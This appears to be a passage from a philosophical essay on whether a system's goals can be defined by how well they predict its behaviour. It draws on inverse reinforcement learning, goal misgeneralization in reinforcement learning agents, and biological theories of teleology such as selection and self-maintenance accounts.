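Some of these differences don't matter. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call a tie "representational" if the functions express the same preferences in different numbers, such as when one is double the other. They call a tie "experimental" if the functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere nobody has watched the system. They show that an observer who can choose the environments can eliminate the experimental ties, and that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

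*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows exactly how two reward functions can differ and still produce the same noisy choices in a fixed environment. One way is to add a bonus for reaching a state and take it back when the system leaves, which changes the total by the same amount whatever the system does. Another is to change the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same. For example, one reward function might give a crumb for every result, while the other gives amounts that vary by result but average one crumb. An experimenter could tell these two apart by changing the odds of each result.

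Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, observing the same system in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine its reward function, except for a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour. They also explain that this matters because a reward function that only reproduces what a system does now may give the wrong predictions when the system's circumstances change.

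### The seeker and the avoider

These results assume that the observer knows how the system turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes the system's skills and biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with the right planner, because we can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

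A less artificial example is a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time. It could be an efficient seeker, which wants the cheese and usually turns towards it, or an inefficient avoider, which wants to miss the cheese but usually turns the wrong way. In the formula for MEG, the avoider's utilities and rationality parameter *β* both have the opposite sign to the seeker's, so the changes cancel out and both descriptions predict the mouse's behaviour equally well.

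| | Efficient seeker | Inefficient avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of getting the cheese | +1 | −1 |
| Utility of missing it | −1 | +1 |
| Rationality parameter *β* | ln 2 | −ln 2 |
| Probability of turning towards the cheese | 80% | 80% |
| How often it gets what it wants | 80% | 20% |

Moving the cheese doesn't distinguish the two mice, because both follow it. Kenton and colleagues proposed changing how slippery the ice is, but that doesn't distinguish them either. A seeker that has learned about the change will adjust, and so will an avoider that is just as reliably wrong.

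Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simpler explanation doesn't settle which goal the system has. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together. A program for the seeker needs only a small addition to become a program for the avoider. Small additions also produce pairs that nobody would accept, such as a system that has no goal and simply behaves as it does, or one whose goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs.

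A strict preference for shorter programs would still favour the seeker slightly, because the avoider's program has two extra minus signs. But this advantage depends on the programming language. If the only search command finds the lowest value, the programmer has to write "get the cheese" as "find the turn with the lowest value of minus cheese", which is the avoider's program.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation of human behaviour we would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe our biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

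Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what counts as a likely goal or as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't provide them. They infer that people share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The predictive definition already assumes that a system tends to take the actions that make its goal more likely. By this definition, a mouse that reliably goes to the cheese has the goal of reaching it. On the evidential reading, the mouse could still want to avoid the cheese and be reliably bad at it, but its behaviour would never show this.

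This assumption seems mild for mice but is harder to accept for people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who fail to achieve a goal within their reach didn't necessarily want to fail. Someone who wants to stop smoking may still light a cigarette every evening, and an observer who watches only in the evenings would think they just want to smoke. Watching for longer can help. If the smoker also buys nicotine patches and throws away half-full packets, the competing goals of smoking and quitting predict more of this behaviour than the goal of smoking alone. But the predictive definition still can't identify what someone wants if everything they do works against it.

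### Changing the conditions

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagines a robot that moves forward, sweeps a camera across the scene and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room with a grey projector that produces a hologram of a blue object. Each time it enters, the robot shoots at the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it starts shooting yellow objects and does nothing to remove the lens.

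The goal of destroying blue objects predicts none of this. One reader suggested that the robot wants to see less blue, which would explain why it shoots yellow objects through the lens. But another reader pointed out that such a robot would shoot out its own camera, which Alexander's robot is not programmed to do. We could add exceptions for lenses and holograms to the goal, but Alexander regards this as overfitting, or adjusting a theory to match each observation without learning anything general. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Bennett's condition gives the same result, since one short rule covers everything the robot does.

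A single shot at a hologram would prove little, because a person who wanted to destroy blue objects might be fooled too. So Alexander also imagines giving the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaching the module how projectors work. The robot still fires at the hologram, because what the module knows has no effect on the laser.

Researchers later found similar failures in trained systems. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They rewarded the network for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the network still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

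In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" had predicted the same behaviour. Moving the coin ruled out the first, but the agent might still have been trying to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore made a wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but a definition based on behaviour still has to assign the agent the goal of going right, because that goal fits what it did.

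They also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, though nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape. This is relevant to Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They argue that the mouse can still be directed at the cheese, because a goal depends partly on the environment. If an experimenter offered the mouse something yellow that isn't cheese and the mouse chose it, "cheese" would still predict the mouse's behaviour in its usual surroundings, but "something yellow" would predict more of its behaviour overall.

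A system that fails in new conditions may have a different goal, or it may have no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' test to tell these cases apart in a small grid. One policy kept going to where the goal had been during training, and the test gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. Another had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and the test gave about a 7% probability that it was an agent.

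The success rate can also be misleading, because an agent that just runs into the coin can look like one that wants it but often fails. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the levels. A simple baseline that kept moving right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.50% of the time just by running into it. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

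Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later examined how much variety in training is enough to prevent the failure. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere in a level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made the idea more precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so it could learn to go to the cheese or just to the corner. They call a maze "distinguishing" if at least one of the best routes to the corner is not a best route to the cheese. With standard training, the mouse favoured the corner unless at least about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing.

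They then tried methods that select the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods worked with only 1% distinguishing mazes. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst in distinguishing mazes, so the methods find them and use them more often. An observer who wants to identify a system's goal needs the same kind of maze, because the two goals predict different behaviour there. The methods became less reliable as distinguishing mazes became rarer, and most could not create them if training never included any.

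Training had already fixed how the CoinRun agent would respond to a moved coin before anyone moved it. "Get the coin" and "go right" predicted its behaviour equally well only in the levels people had tried by then. If the definition also covers other levels, then even on the constitutive reading the agent's goal was always to go right.

### Is the goal in the system or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise the idea, which they trace to Dennett, that we may attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On that view, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and no further fact determines which goal is the real one. They also argue that a measure requires an exact definition of the goal and a model of the agent's situation, and that the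 result depends on both. In their view, a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They accept that such scores can still be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader claim about agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. On the account they adopt, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior choice, and call the four choices together a reference frame. For example, the physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that when someone uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, a fixed rule linking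 inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which we could describe as having that goal. Similarly, a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need some principle, such as a preference for goals that are simple or useful in prediction. Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. They suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose a frame, but they leave open which principles are defensible. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work.

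*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes identifying agency by how a system processes information instead.

A realist, who thinks that systems really have goals, can accept that goals are relative to a frame and still think they are real. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train. Yet trains really move, and once we have chosen where to measure from, there is a right answer about how fast. Similarly, once an observer has chosen the variables, the baseline and the range of conditions, a mouse's score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If two mice in the same corridor score 0.69 and zero under the same model, the difference must come from the mice. Rajcic and Søgaard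 are right that a score describes how well a model fits a system, but that fit depends partly on the system.

The comparison with speed has a weakness, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another and nobody has such rules for goals. The system's behaviour, though, is the same in every frame. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin however we describe it, and if we describe it as trying to get the coin, we will predict this badly. The choice between descriptions is therefore less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest.

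We still have to choose which conditions to include and how heavily to penalise complicated goals. When the answer depends on these choices, "the mouse wants cheese" is incomplete until we specify them, just as "the train is doing 60" is incomplete until we say what the speed is relative to.

If two descriptions agree in every possible test, someone who holds the constitutive reading can say they describe the same goal, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. The seeker and the avoider would then be the same mouse under two descriptions. Someone who holds the evidential reading can insist that the two differ, but must then find the difference in something other than behaviour, such as the mouse's history or its internal workings.

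## How does the definition compare with teleological accounts?

We could explain why swallows fly south in autumn by citing hormones and shortening days, or by saying that they go to escape the cold. The second explanation is teleological, which means it explains something by what it is for. Biologists have long been uneasy about such explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised 2026) lists Ernst Mayr's reasons, including that they seem to make the future cause the present, to require a special life force, or to attribute minds to things that have none.

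Teleological accounts of goals are meant to avoid these problems by giving a respectable basis for what makes a state a goal, such as an evolutionary history or a benefit. The predictive definition does not require a state to have any such basis to count as a goal.

Okasha finds that biologists attribute goals in three contexts. One is the study of processes that reliably reach an endpoint despite disturbances, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog. Another is research on animal minds, where behaviour counts as goal-directed only if it comes from something like a belief and a desire. The third is evolutionary biology, where biologists treat an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. They might say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks the bee doesn't really want anything, because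 its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. In this context, "goal" means the behaviour's evolutionary function.

On the predictive definition, a bee has the goal of removing workers' eggs if assuming that goal predicts what it eats better than a short rule does, such as one about how the eggs smell. Neither the bee's evolutionary history nor the simplicity of its nervous system settles whether it has this goal.

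### What makes a state a goal?

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Tugby, in *Teleology*, points out that this definition covers hearts, which exist because they pump blood, and also chairs, which people make because they are comfortable to sit on. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed versions based on natural selection. We can extend these theories from functions to goals by saying that a state is the goal of a behaviour if the behaviour exists because it brought about that state in the past.

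Appealing to a trait's history is attractive mainly because it provides a standard of success. A diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to, because pumping is the reason hearts exist. But a trait's history may not reveal its current function. Sea turtles use their flippers to dig holes for their eggs, and digging seems to be one of the flippers' current functions, whether or not selection originally favoured them for it.

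A behaviour's evolutionary history may not single out one goal either. Okasha observes that if one result of a behaviour leads to another that helps the animal survive, the earlier result helps it survive too. Selection favoured a frog's snap at a fly both because it put the fly in the frog's mouth and because it filled the frog's stomach. On the predictive definition, an experimenter could separate these goals by offering the frog flies with no food value, but no experiment can change which effects helped the frog's ancestors.

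Bedau thinks pendulums and marbles aren't goal-directed because their behaviour lacks value. To test this, he imagines an animal with an organ of balance that works like a marble in a bowl. The animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble rolls just as it would in any bowl, but its return to the bottom now helps the animal, and Bedau thinks this makes the marble part of a goal-directed system. Being part of a complicated system wouldn't be enough, since a solar system could contain a simple equilibrium without anything in it having a goal.

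Bedau calls something good for a creature if it promotes or is part of the creature's own interests, which don't depend on what anyone else thinks of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to keep going, but nothing is good for a whirlpool. Explaining this difference would require a theory of value, which Bedau leaves for another occasion.

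Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer a possible explanation. Living things have to keep producing the parts they are made of, or they die. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because its pumping sustains the rest of the body, which the heart depends on in turn. Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea to habits, which guide the behaviour that strengthens them, as a riverbed channels the water that carves it deeper. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but many habits that support one another form an identity, which the animal's actions can sustain or damage. Particular goals serve larger ones. Someone at a party looks for a glass to have a drink, and drinks partly to feel at ease. The highest goal is to maintain the whole network of habits. Unlike selection theories, this account depends only on how the animal is organised now.

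According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist Daniel McShea and colleagues instead attribute a system's goal-directed behaviour to a larger field around it, which directs what the system does without fully determining it. In an embryo, for example, a gradient of gene expression guides the cells within it. Critics find this account too permissive because it would also count a marble in a bowl as goal-directed, since gravity is a field that leads the marble back to the bottom. One possible response, which Tugby connects with McShea's work, is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but less so than a homing missile.

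Tugby doubts that anyone can explain goals in terms that don't already involve ends. He grounds goals in powers, each of which points towards some outcome. Salt, for example, has the power to dissolve even if it never gets wet. An electron's charge also points towards certain effects, but Tugby counts a power as goal-directed only if it belongs to a complex system and shows plasticity and persistence.

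To explain how something could point towards an outcome that never happens, Tugby says that it points towards a type of outcome, and that types exist in the abstract even if nothing of that type ever occurs. On this view, someone can have the goal of flying a spaceship faster than light. Tugby is less sure about a mathematician who tries to prove a false conjecture, because there may be no type for something logically impossible. The predictive definition doesn't require abstract types here, because the mathematician's goal can help us predict what she does, just as the alchemist's did.

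### Four difficult cases

These accounts agree about most ordinary mice, so it takes stranger cases to separate them.

The first is a moth circling a lamp. Suppose that moths steer by keeping the brightest light above their backs, and that this kept their ancestors level when the brightest thing was the night sky. Near a lamp, the same steering makes a moth fly in circles.

The duplicate mouse is adapted from a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of him. In this version, the lightning produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a mouse, which has no ancestors. The other two cases are a heat-seeking missile and a frog that hatches with defective eyes and always snaps an inch to the left of the fly.

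The table gives the goal that each account most naturally assigns.

| What makes a goal | Moth | Duplicate mouse | Missile | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Keeping the light above its back, if anything | Cheese | The hottest thing in view | Flies, if its other behaviour fits |
| Past selection | Flying level | None at first | Aircraft, if a designer's choices count as selection | Flies |
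| Benefit | Flying level, but not reaching the lamp | Cheese | Aircraft, if hitting them benefits someone | Flies, if a benefit it never gets can count |
| Self-maintenance | Flying level, if it responds to failure | Cheese | None of its own | Flies, if it responds to failure |
| Outside fields | Wherever the light guides it | Cheese, guided by the smell | The source of the heat | Unclear |
| Powers | Whatever its power to steer points towards | Cheese | Aircraft | Flies |

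The goal of keeping the light above its back predicts that the moth will circle the lamp, and that it will roll upside down when it flies over a lamp on the ground. The goal of reaching the lamp predicts its behaviour badly, since a moth with that goal could fly straight there. But Bennett would say the moth has no goal at all, because the rule that predicts its behaviour is so short. A selection theorist would say the moth is trying to fly level and failing, whereas under the predictive definition its circling is a success if the moth has a goal at all.

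The duplicate mouse is the hardest case for selection theories. It runs to the cheese, finds a way round obstacles and follows the cheese when someone moves it. On the predictive definition, it has all the original mouse's goals, because it would behave the same way in every situation. But on Millikan's and Neander's theories, its heart is not for pumping and getting the cheese is not its goal, because it has no ancestors for selection to have acted on. Wright's looser wording allows its heart to be for pumping within an hour, because by then the heart is still there partly because it has been pumping.

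Tugby notes that theories based on a system's present organisation allow a system that came about by accident to have goals. Defenders of selection-based theories could reply that biology doesn't need to account for such improbable cases. They could also adopt the evidential reading of prediction and say that an accidental duplicate of an animal behaves in ways that are misleading evidence of a goal. But then they would have to predict everything the duplicate does by assuming a goal they deny it has, and nothing in the duplicate itself would explain why they deny it.

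Guided missiles are a problem for accounts that base goals on benefit. Bedau treats them as a clear case of goal-directedness, and a missile usually serves the people who fire it. But suppose one is fired by accident and chases an aircraft that nobody wants to hit. It steers exactly as it would in battle, though hitting the aircraft would benefit no one. A defender of the value account must either deny that this missile has a goal or appeal to the benefits that such missiles usually bring. Barandiaran and Rama would say the missile has no goal of its own, whether it is fired in battle or by accident. They argue that when a machine misses a goal its designers gave it, the failure has no consequences for the machine.

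The predictive definition and Tugby's account differ over the goal of a missile that follows a flare dropped by its target aircraft. Tugby thinks the missile still had the goal of destroying the aircraft. But "it heads for the hottest thing in view" predicts the turn towards the flare, and "it heads for the aircraft" does not. On the predictive definition, the missile achieved its goal, and any mistake was the designers'. If the missile had turned towards the flare, detected the difference and swung back to the aircraft, its behaviour would support attributing to it the goal of reaching the aircraft.

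### When is a miss a mistake?

A goal sets a standard that behaviour can fail to meet. A frog that snaps to the left of a fly has failed to catch it, whereas an observer who expected a catch has made a wrong prediction. The predictive definition seems to provide a standard only for observers. Worse, observers can improve their predictions by changing the goal they attribute to the frog. If the frog always snaps an inch to the left of the fly, the goal "hit the spot an inch to the left of the fly" predicts every snap, and the frog's misses count as successes.

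Bedau raises a similar objection to defining goals by persistence and plasticity. If a defective system kept returning to the wrong state, that state would count as its goal. For instance, if diseased kidneys kept the water in an animal's blood at 85 per cent instead of 90, their goal would be 85 per cent and they would be achieving it. Barandiaran and Rama see the same problem in defining goals as attractors, the states in which a system tends to settle. Wherever a system ended up would be its goal, so it could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

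The predictive definition has somewhat less trouble here, because a target state has to predict what a system does along the way as well as where it ends up. If we assume that an animal wants to die, for example, we will predict its response to a leopard badly. A goal hypothesis can also allow for failure to reach the goal. If a mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best version of the hypothesis gives the wrong turn a probability of 20%, so the hypothesis still holds when the mouse misses its target.

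This still doesn't make the wrong turn a mistake, just as a biased coin that usually lands heads hasn't made a mistake when it lands tails. The coin doesn't respond to the result. Barandiaran and Rama's account helps here because it requires that failure affect what the system does next. The system may adjust its movements, try another method, or give up and turn to a different goal. A washing machine stuck repeating the same programme does none of these things. Barandiaran and Rama remark that a behaviourist could describe all these possible responses as dispositions, so the predictive definition can use them too.

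Suppose the mouse takes a wrong turn, to which the cheese hypothesis gave a probability of 20%. The observer's loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. At each of its next two steps, the mouse can move towards the cheese or away from it, and suppose the hypothesis gives a probability of 90% to moving towards it. If the mouse does so both times, the observer loses about 0.85 bits less per step than by guessing, or 1.7 bits less in all, which more than makes up for the extra 1.3 bits lost on the wrong turn. If the mouse keeps moving away from the cheese, the observer falls further behind guessing with each step.

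The best predictive reply, then, is that a miss is the system's own mistake when the goal it missed also predicts how it responds. The frog is a harder case because it may never improve its aim. But suppose a fly wanders into its mouth, and the frog swallows it and stops snapping for a while. The goal of catching flies predicts this, while the goal of hitting a spot to their left does not. If the goal of catching flies predicted the frog's behaviour no better than the other goal in any situation, the predictive definition would give us no reason to say that the frog was missing. Barandiaran and Rama would also hesitate to attribute a goal to such a frog, since they don't count blind repetition as pursuing one.

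The psychologist Jean Piaget described a mistake of this kind in human infants. An adult hides a toy at place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy at place B, again in full view. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it reaches for A.

"Reach for A" predicts the infant's reaches on every trial, including the last, where "get the toy" fails. On that evidence alone, the infant would have made no error. But Barandiaran and Rama collect findings that count against this description. Infants do not reliably make the error when they look for the toy instead of reaching for it, and they do better at B if they stand up to search. "Get the toy" fits these results, whereas "reach for A" does not explain why looking or standing up should matter.

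In another version, researchers moved the infants to the opposite side of the table after the trials at A. The infants then found the toy at B because they kept searching to their left. A habit of movement therefore predicts where they search more accurately than a preference for place A does. Barandiaran and Rama describe the error as a failure of coordination between the infant's patterns of movement, and so between its means and its end. We can describe it in much the same way using the predictive definition. The goal of getting the toy predicts most of what the infant does, and a leftover habit predicts the reach that fails to get it. That reach is a mistake because the infant is trying to get the toy, which we can find out without asking what selection favoured in its ancestors.

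This reply covers mistakes in pursuing a goal, but not mistakes about which goal to have. The diseased kidneys correct every departure from 85 per cent, and we can't tell from that pattern that the figure ought to be 90. We could compare them with other kidneys, as in the philosopher Christopher Boorse's theory, which bases normal function on what is typical of the species. But as Tugby notes, a pandemic could stop most hearts from beating, and a stopped heart would still be defective. Boorse answers that we should consider what is typical over a longer period, which seems to mean anything from two lifetimes to a thousand years.

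It is simpler to concede that, under the predictive definition, the goal of these kidneys is 85 per cent, and that we need facts about selection or the animal's health to explain why this is bad. This is a limit of the definition, but not obviously a fault. People can pursue bad goals very competently, and a definition that ruled out bad goals would be worse.

### Does a goal explain anything?

Attributing a goal to a system may help us predict its behaviour without explaining it, as a falling barometer does with a storm. If we say that a mouse wants the cheese, we may be able to predict which way it will turn but not explain why.

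The worry is more serious on the constitutive reading, where citing the goal comes close to saying that the mouse turned left because it is the kind of mouse that turns left. Tugby makes a similar objection to Nagel, using the example of a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. Either the dog would leave if the door opened because it has the goal of getting out, or it has this goal because it would leave if the door opened. Nagel and anyone who holds the constitutive reading have to choose the second option, so they can't use the dog's goal to explain why it would leave if the door opened.

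Tugby prefers to say that the dog's powers explain it. But he reports that critics of this kind of view find a basic, unexplained directedness no easier to understand than the disposition it was meant to explain.

Citing a goal can still explain behaviour in a more modest way. We learn that the mouse didn't turn left by habit or accident, and that it would have turned right if the cheese had been on the right. Nagel thought that teleological and mechanical explanations differ largely in emphasis, the former on the endpoint of a process and the latter on the conditions that lead to it.

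Another option is to explain goal-directed behaviour instead of using goals as explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of the cybernetic approach used feedback mechanisms to explain how an animal keeps returning to a target, and natural selection to explain why it has those mechanisms. This suits the predictive definition well, because the definition picks out a pattern in behaviour and leaves open what produced it.

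In practice, an assumption can predict a system's behaviour without explaining it. Predatory *Portia* spiders take detours round obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the ground before they set off. An observer who assumes that the spider has planned a route can predict where it will go. But Okasha cites experiments showing that the spider follows a simple rule based on whether it can see horizontal lines. He concludes that explaining its route by beliefs and desires would hinder our understanding of it. The spider may still have the goal of reaching its prey, since the rule usually leads it there. The experiments refute the claim that it plans its route, which goes further than saying it has that goal.

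Evolutionary explanations in terms of goals leave out mechanisms. Saying that a swallow migrates "to escape the cold" doesn't explain what makes it set off on a particular day, and someone who forgets this may assume the bird thinks about winter. But such explanations are simple, because they let a biologist treat the very different traits involved in finding food, keeping warm and attracting mates as means to survival and reproduction.

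Okasha argues that this economy depends on the organism having what he calls unity of purpose. Individual traits have functions, but a goal belongs to the whole animal, so we can treat the animal as an agent only if its traits mostly work towards the same end. They don't always do so. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm than normal, but the genes spread because they benefited the X chromosome rather than the fly.

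An ant infected with a liver fluke is an even clearer example. It forages like any other ant, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where it is more likely to be eaten by a sheep, which the fluke must enter to complete its life cycle. Supposing that the ant aims to survive predicts its foraging but not its climb, which we can predict from what the fluke needs. A single score for the whole day would hide this difference. Scoring foraging and climbing separately would show where one goal stops predicting the ant's behaviour and another starts, but we would need biology to discover the fluke.

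Since these accounts answer different questions, we may not have to choose one. Tugby describes how the philosopher Justin Garson, a pluralist about functions, separates the question of why a trait is there from the question of what it does. Likewise, we can say both that the goal of keeping the light above its back best predicts the moth's flight and that moths have this way of steering because it helps them fly level.

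The duplicate mouse is harder to settle, because the accounts disagree about whether it has any goal at all. A pluralist can say that it has a goal in the predictive sense, even though selection gave its behaviour no function. This seems right, but it makes "does the mouse have a goal?" an incomplete question until we know whether the person asking wants to predict the mouse or to learn how it came to behave as it does.

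## Does having a goal require beliefs, desires or an inner representation?

The duplicate mouse has no ancestors, but its brain is the same as the original's. Anyone who thinks a goal is something inside an animal can therefore say that the duplicate has a goal as soon as it exists. On the causal theory of action, the goal is a desire, which combines with beliefs to produce the animal's behaviour. A less demanding theory requires only an inner representation of the target. The predictive definition doesn't require beliefs, desires or an inner representation, although Dennett's intentional stance does involve beliefs and desires.

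### Three stances

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting a system. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But we need the physical stance to predict what the clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

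We take the intentional stance when we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as that somebody lied. He applies the strategy to people, birds and clams, and quotes an electrician who said that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

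Dennett holds that any system that is reliably predictable in this way has beliefs and desires. On his view, having a particular belief just means that the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour includes that belief.

Dennett says that once the strategy works on something, we try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, and that a state is a representation because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour. In a thermostat, the state that stands for "too cold" would stand for something else if someone connected the device to a water tank or a train. A person's inner states fit their surroundings far more tightly, and would fit almost no others. Dennett sees no point between the thermostat and the person at which real representation begins.

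If he is right, requiring an inner representation excludes fewer systems than it seems to. A thermostat arguably meets the requirement, because its setting guides its behaviour towards the target. Anyone who wants to exclude thermostats has to require a richer kind of representation and explain what makes it richer.

### Goals without beliefs

The predictive definition requires less than the intentional stance. We can predict how a car's cruise control will behave from its set speed without attributing beliefs to it. MEG likewise requires a utility function but no beliefs.

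The predictive definition can cover processes that nobody would explain by beliefs. Okasha recounts a dispute about a tadpole's growth into a frog. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield held that we extend the idea of a goal to any process that comes from an inner state analogous to wanting. Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole's genes usefully resembles a desire. With the predictive definition, we can set that dispute aside and ask whether the adult form helps us predict how the tadpole will develop, for instance after an injury.

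A target state alone is less useful for prediction when the system is misinformed. Suppose a mouse sees someone put cheese at the left end of the corridor, and an experimenter, hidden by a screen, then moves it to the right end. One observer assumes the mouse will go wherever the cheese is, and gives the right a probability of 95%. Another assumes the mouse wants the cheese and believes it is on the left, and gives the left 95%. When the mouse goes left, the first observer loses 4.3 bits and the second loses 0.07.

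The first observer could predict better, still without mentioning beliefs, by using what the mouse has seen. MEG does this by making its model policy depend on the information available to the mouse. But MEG calculates expected utility from the real odds, which the mouse may not know. If the experimenter moves the cheese in 80% of trials and the mouse keeps going to where it last saw it, the mouse will usually miss. The best-fitting goal under MEG would then be avoiding cheese. To identify the goal correctly, the observer has to suppose that the mouse expects the cheese to stay put. The observer could test this by letting the mouse see the cheese throughout, since the mouse would then find the cheese unless it was avoiding it.

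This definition doesn't require a system with a goal to have beliefs, but an observer often has a good reason to include them in a description of the system. Okasha describes scrub jays that delay hiding food while other birds are watching, or hide it where the others can't see. The researchers who studied them argue that only beliefs, desires and memories explain this. A sceptic could instead suggest a rule such as "wait while another bird is near". Adding either the rule or the beliefs makes the description longer, which is justified only if the addition helps predict what the jays do in new situations.

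### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses pictures made of dots to answer the charge that beliefs are useful fictions. Goals may seem open to the same charge if we ascribe them because they help us predict. He printed rectangles of 900 dots that formed five black bars, then corrupted them with different amounts of random noise. Someone can send such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by sending the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions.

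If one dot in a hundred has the wrong colour, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. If one in four is wrong, the list takes about 730 bits, still fewer than listing every dot. If half are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this standard, the cleaning robot's tendency to head for its dock is real even if nobody has noticed it.

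The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder case. Suppose Martians knew so much physics that they could predict everything on Wall Street by tracking the particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so it might seem that from their point of view we have none.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing an objective pattern. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors. But they would not see that countless other movements, even by another person, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

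He also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what follows a telephone call. A woman answers, learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy wine. The human, who hears her side of the call, predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating many other events, including that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash, and the human's success looks like magic to it.

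The saving in calculation is easiest to see in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise goes off. Under these rules alone, a large enough arrangement of cells can do anything a computer can, including play chess. Dennett compares predicting a chess-playing arrangement by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, which takes something like 10¹⁸ calculations, with predicting it by working out white's best move in your head.

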